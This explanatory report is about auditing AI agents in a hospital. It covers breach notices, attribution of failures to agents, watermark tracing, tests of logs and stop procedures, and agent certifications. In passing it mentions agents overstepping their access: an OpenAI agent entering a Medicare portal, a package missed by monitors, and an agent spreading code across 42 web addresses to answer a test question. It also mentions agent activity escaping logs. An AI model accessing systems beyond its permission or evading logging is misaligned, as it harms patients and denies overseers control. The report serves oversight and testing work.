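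OpenAI's 29-day delay was avoidable. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

A first notice should tell affected organisations which systems a model entered and which passwords to change, and leave the cause open. An early notice may be wrong, which is a real reason to wait. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations within three days, published within a week and then had to withdraw part of its explanation. But the withdrawn part was of little use to those organisations. They needed to know about the systems and passwords, and Anthropic could establish that quickly.

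In its first notice, the hospital could tell the second patient what information it sent, when, to which insurer, and whether the insurer has deleted it. Waiting 29 days would fall within HIPAA's 60-day limit but could still count as unreasonable delay. If the hospital has to alert another organisation, it should phone a named security contact and confirm that someone has read the message.

### Whether software can find the responsible agent and step

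When a task shared by several agents fails, investigators have to determine which agent made the mistake that caused the failure, a problem researchers call failure attribution. The best-known early test is Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people have marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the task succeed.

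In the billing example, the decisive step would be the search by surname. The harm occurred at the email step, but the search had already put the second record in the model's context.

The best method on Who&When identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in only 14.2 per cent, even with the complete log. Steps are harder to identify because they far outnumber agents and an early mistake can look reasonable until its consequences appear. The language models in that test are now far out of date, so current ones probably do better.

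Anthropic's tests of its monitors provide more recent evidence on a related task, detecting from a full transcript that a model has done something seriously wrong. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents. The monitors that missed the malicious package had a complete record, so the failure was in interpreting it.

A breach may also be harder to attribute than the failures in Who&When. Those tasks had visibly failed, whereas the billing agent completed its task and sent the summary, so software looking for the cause would first have to detect that something had gone wrong. The hospital can help by stating the problem precisely, for example "find the step at which patient P-2291's data entered this task". If the log has a field for patient numbers, an ordinary database query can answer that. Otherwise, a language model's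 answer is a reasonable starting point, but a person should check it before the hospital blames a colleague or a supplier.

### Recovering authorship when the logs are missing

Sometimes only the text of an agent's summary survives. For example, the insurer might paste it into its own system, which removes all information about where it came from. If several agents contributed to the summary, the hospital may want to know which one wrote the paragraph about the second patient.

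Nian and colleagues tested a method, called implicit execution tracing, for identifying which agent wrote each part of a text. As each agent generates text, the method slightly shifts its word probabilities in a pattern set by a secret key. A reader won't notice the difference. An auditor with the register of keys can later slide a window along the text, score each stretch against every agent's pattern, and look for the points where the best match changes. Those points mark where one agent's writing ends and another's begins.

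The tests used groups of four to six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The method attributed 81.8 to 86.7 per cent of tokens (the short pieces of text that models generate) to the right agent. The segments it recovered overlapped with the true ones by 81 to 84 per cent. It was better at recovering the order of the agents' contributions, with similarity scores of 0.91 to 0.95.

In a harder test, with every agent identifier removed, the method attributed only 21.5 to 24.5 per cent correctly at the agent level. Nian and colleagues report that other methods scored between 0 and 4.2 per cent, but picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17 to 25 per cent of the time. The other methods scored well below that, so the measure may be stricter than a simple choice among known agents. Still, at least three quarters of the method's attributions were wrong, too many for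 a hospital to discipline anyone or blame a supplier on that basis.

Even with the better figures, the method would be of limited use for the billing email. It identifies who wrote a passage, but a search of patient records leaves no passage to examine. It can't recover the search terms, the records returned, the clerk's request or an approval. It shows the order in which agents contributed to the final text, but not which agents communicated with each other. Nian and colleagues accept that it can't check whether an agent followed a policy or repair an altered record, and they don't regard it as a substitute for good logging.

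Hiding a pattern in the agents' text also requires preparation, just as logging does. The hospital would have to set it up before the agents wrote anything, and keep the keys safe. If an outside company hosts the model, that company would probably have to add the pattern itself. An organisation able to do this could more easily have saved a log entry with the agent's name.

Investigators outside the organisation have even less to work with. Transluce, a non-profit research group, looks for traces of AI agents on the public internet. Its *Incident Investigations* labels two of its five cases "Model and operator unknown". In one of them, an agent split its code across 42 web addresses to analyse a piano recording for a test question. Anyone who looked could see the activity, but only the operator's records could link it to an organisation, a task and a person.

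## Testing whether the controls work

Suppose the hospital's engineers say the gateway, the log and the stop procedure are ready, and the chief privacy officer has to accept or reject them. She didn't build them and can't tell from the design whether they work, but she can ask for five tests and write down the pass marks before anyone runs them. No law sets these marks, so the ones below are proposals for this hospital.

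| Test | What the tester does | Pass mark | Usual way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Carries out at least 300 known actions and looks for them in the log | None missing | Retries, sub-agents or unofficial routes leave no entry |
| Integrity | Alters and shortens copies of the log, then runs the verification | It detects every change to entries covered by an outside root, and accepts an untouched copy | The verification compares the log only with itself |
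| Stopping | Orders a stop while an agent is busy and counts its later calls | No more than two calls, and nothing afterwards from a queue or sub-agent | A queued email still goes out |
| Reconstruction | Asks an outsider to explain one past action | A complete and correct answer within one business day | The outsider needs help from the engineer who built the log |
| Decidability | Tries to settle the ten most important rules from the record | The record settles every rule a program could check, and holds the text a person needs to judge the rest | A required field exists but is empty |

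### Coverage: planting known actions

The tester has agents search for fictional patients and send emails to a test address, lists these actions, and later looks for each one in the log. The people who run the log shouldn't know which actions are on the list. Datadog Security Labs found the gaps in Copilot Studio's log this way. Its researchers created an agent, changed its settings, published it and shared it. They waited 24 hours in case entries arrived late, then compared the log with Microsoft's list of the events that the log records.

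If the log misses a share p of all calls, the chance that it still contains all n planted ones is (1 − p)^n. The highest loss rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

This is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons whose patients had not yet had a particular complication, and stated it for samples of more than 30.

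If the hospital plants 300 actions and the log records them all, it can be 95 per cent confident that the log loses less than about 1 per cent of calls. At 200,000 calls a day, up to about 2,000 could still be lost. If the log recorded all of 3,000 planted actions, that limit would fall to about 200 a day, and with 30,000 it would fall to about 20. A script could plant a few thousand actions over several days.

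After a failed test, engineers should repair the fault before testing again. A log that loses 0.5 per cent of calls has a 22 per cent chance of passing a test with 300 planted actions. If the engineers were allowed three attempts without a repair, the chance of passing at least once would be 53 per cent. The privacy officer should therefore receive the results of every attempt.

The calculation also assumes that the planted actions resemble the real ones. Suppose sub-agents make 5 per cent of the hospital's calls, or 10,000 a day. A random sample of 300 calls would include about 15 from sub-agents. Even if the log contained all 15, it could still be missing up to 18 per cent of sub-agent calls, or 1,800 a day. If testers planted a separate 300 sub-agent calls and the log contained them all, that limit would fall to about 100 a day.

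Retries need the same attention because software often treats a refused call differently from a successful one. Dai and colleagues traced SWE-agent's missing tool calls partly to its limit of one call per reply. The tester should therefore include searches that the gateway will block, calls with invalid arguments, and requests that prompt the model to make several calls at once.

Unofficial routes include an old developer password for the database, a supplier's own link to patient records, and a tool that runs scripts. The tester should try each of them with fictional data. The controls pass if every attempt either fails to connect or has an entry in the log, so a single unlogged query fails the test. The rule of three doesn't apply, because these attempts aren't a random sample.

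The wording of a request can also affect what gets logged. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Microsoft 365 Copilot left no log entry for a file it had summarised when the user asked it not to link to the file. A tester who always used the same prompt could have missed this. Faults can also be intermittent. Microsoft's engineers couldn't reproduce the faults that Datadog found in Copilot Studio after the repair. If an event reaches the log half the time, a test with one planted action has a 50 per cent chance of missing the fault, while a test with five has about a 3 per cent chance.

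Planted actions can also reveal a call that is missing from every log, because the tester has a separate list of them. The hospital would miss such a call in its regular comparison of the gateway's log with the database and mail server logs.

### Integrity: altering a copy of the log

The tester makes several copies of one day's log and leaves one untouched. In the others, an administrator edits an entry, deletes an entry from the middle, cuts off the last 50 entries, or edits an entry and recalculates every later hash. She should use her normal access so that the test also shows whether she can reach the signing key.

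The verification also has to reject the shortened copy and the recalculated copy, which it can do only by checking them against a root and an entry count held outside the hospital. The tester should also delete some entries added after the last root was saved outside the hospital, and report how many can be removed without detection.

Detecting an altered log is useful only if someone is told about it. The tester should run an altered copy of the log through the scheduled verification and check that the alarm reaches someone who doesn't administer the log.

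### Stopping: a timed drill

The tester gives the billing agent a batch of fictional claims, so that it makes about 20 calls a minute. She also schedules an email for an hour later, has the agent start a sub-agent, and leaves one approval request open. Then she raises an alarm with the security officer on duty.

She records the time from the alarm to the stop order, and the time from that order to the agent's last call. A gateway block that takes five seconds to work would let through about two calls after the order. She should count these calls in the database and mail server logs, not the gateway's. She should keep watching until the email's scheduled send time has passed and every token the agent held has expired. A clerk should also try to approve the open request, and the system should reject the approval.

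This drill should take place at night, with the staff who would be on duty, because drills tend to go well when the engineers who built the system run them on an idle agent in office hours. The hospital also needs a separate drill for each platform, since blocking an agent on Microsoft's platform doesn't show that anyone can block one that came with the patient-record software. The drill for the agent that looks up drug doses should use a test copy.

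### Reconstruction: one action, one outsider, one day

The outsider could be an internal auditor or someone from another hospital, but not anyone who helped build the log. The tester gives the outsider the time and recipient of one email. The outsider has to work out who asked for it, which agent sent it, which records the agent read, what the email disclosed, which policy allowed it and whether anyone approved it.

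The best email to use is one planted for the coverage test, because the tester already knows the right answers. If the hospital deletes some content after 90 days, it should repeat the test with an email older than that. The measured time should include the outsider's wait for access to each system, which can easily take longer than the search. Half of the organisations in Kiteworks' 2026 survey could not produce a complete record of AI data access within a business day.

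Each statement in the answer should cite an entry and name the system that wrote the entry. This is especially important if the outsider uses a language model. Dai and colleagues gave three models the records of coding agents' runs, and the models identified the fault in 74 to 91 per cent of them. But the models overstated the share of their evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points.

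### Decidability: the ten most important rules

For each rule, the tester takes some real entries from the record and tries to decide whether the rule was followed. Suppose the record is enough to check six of the hospital's ten rules. Two of the others need information that the record lacks. Checking "Only billing staff may start the billing agent" requires the clerk's department on that day, and checking "the agent deletes its working copies within 24 hours" requires an entry for each deletion. The hospital fails the test until it adds both to the record.

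The last two rules require judgement. Under them, a summary must not contain another patient's information or more than the insurer needs. The record passes on these rules if it holds the text of the email and the claim, so that a person can compare them.

The program that checks the rules also needs testing. Zhao proposes planting known violations in complete records and then deleting fields, though this method has not yet been tried. At the hospital, the tester could plant an email that lacks a required approval and confirm that the program reports a violation. She would then remove the approval field from a copy of the log. The program should return "undecidable". If it returns "complied" instead, the hospital can't rely on any of its "complied" results.

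### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose a one-page form, the Auditability Card, for reporting what a system's records can be used to show. Five of its six questions match the five parts of their audit verdict, and the sixth covers what happens when logs are missing. They designed it for research papers, benchmarks, agent frameworks and collections of agent skills, and Zhao suggests that organisations publish it next to their claims about deployed agents. The card has no place for evidence, so the hospital's version, which is filled in with invented results, adds a column for it.

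| Question | The hospital's answer | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Every tool call through the gateway, with its arguments, patient numbers and outcome | First round: 4 of 300 sub-agent calls missing, all retries. After a repair: none missing from 300 new sub-agent calls and 300 ordinary ones |
| Which phases does it cover? | Blocked calls, retries, approvals and hand-offs, but not the internal steps of suppliers' agents | All planted retries and hand-offs present after the repair |
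| Which policies can a program check? | Eight of the ten most important; a person must judge two | Six at first, eight after the hospital added two fields |
| What chain of responsibility is available? | Clerk, agent and sub-agent; for suppliers' agents, only the account | An outsider traced a planted email to the clerk in five hours |
| What protects the record? | Hash chain, signatures and an hourly root held by the auditor | Verification detected every change except the loss of entries newer than the last root |
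| What happens if logs are missing? | The database and mail server logs would show most actions, but not approvals | Not tested |

The card doesn't cover stopping an agent, so the hospital should report its drill separately. If the drill succeeds, the privacy officer could use these results to accept the agents that work through the gateway and hold back the suppliers' agents, whose actions she can't trace to a clerk. She should reject any agent that fails the drill, because the hospital would have no dependable way to limit a breach in progress. If a missing field affects only a minor rule, she could accept the agent on condition that the engineers add the field by a fixed date.

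### What an outside auditor should see in person

*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, describes the outsider's problem with a log as "can I believe this one without believing you". An auditor who only receives files from the hospital still has to believe the hospital. The auditor should therefore choose the planted actions and the past email, attend the drill, collect the database and mail logs directly from those systems, and get the root from whoever holds it outside the hospital.

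A questionnaire can show that the hospital says it has a kill switch, but not how many calls an agent makes after someone uses it or whether the night staff know how to use it.

Reading the log is not enough to detect tampering either. Dai and colleagues made one careful change in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. Of three language models, the one that best told the copies apart flagged 49 per cent of the altered ones and 5 per cent of the untouched ones. When three people judged each copy and the majority decided, they flagged 37 and 10 per cent. A program that compared records with a separate ledger did far better. In a later set of runs, with its rules fixed beforehand, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 untouched records. The records came from short coding tasks, but comparing a hospital's gateway records with those of its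 mail server would work the same way.

Few agent products come with such a second record. Dai and colleagues also audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. They used a language model to read the code. A second model from another company gave the same verdict on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and also found none that fully qualified.

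### Certificates for agents in 2026

AIUC-1 is the most developed certificate specifically for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls covering areas such as security, reliability and accountability, with an annual audit and quarterly technical retests. The tests cover risks that older certificates leave out, including planted instructions and unauthorised actions. ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1* lists UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs among the companies certified by 2026.

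Its logging control requires much less than the coverage test above. myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, which reproduces the control, lists typical evidence as a screenshot of the logging code or settings, or some example log entries. This evidence can show that logging is on, but not that a sub-agent's retries reach the log. The control includes protection against tampering only as a supplemental item.

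Zeltser also points out that the vendor chooses the agent to certify and the auditor, while AIUC writes the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money by insuring bad agents. That incentive is real, but it protects the hospital only against harms the insurance would pay for.

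In October 2026 the AICPA, the US accountants' body behind the widely used SOC 2 reports on service companies' controls, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from such systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

HITRUST, whose security certification is common in US health care, has a more specific logging requirement for AI. The log must record the exact input to the model, its time and origin, the user account, the exact output and the model version. For the billing email, the log would include the two patients' records in the prompt and the model's request to send the email. It wouldn't show whether the mail server sent the email or whether anyone approved it, and the user account could be the one that several agents share.

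A certificate's reliability also depends on how carefully the auditor worked. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 reports. Corporate Compliance Insights reports the allegation that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical. Delve denies the claims. It says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that its materials were standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

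Vendors may instead offer a benchmark score, which is meaningful only when compared with another score. Zhao describes a test of tools that look for agents with more permissions than their tasks need. A set of five rules based on published security guidance scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Flagging every agent scored 0.601. On two of the six data sources, the rules scored slightly lower than flagging every agent.

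A certified vendor should be able to tell the hospital which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and provide the results of the latest quarterly retest. The hospital still has to run its own five tests, because a vendor's certificate doesn't cover the hospital's shared accounts, old database passwords or night-shift staff.
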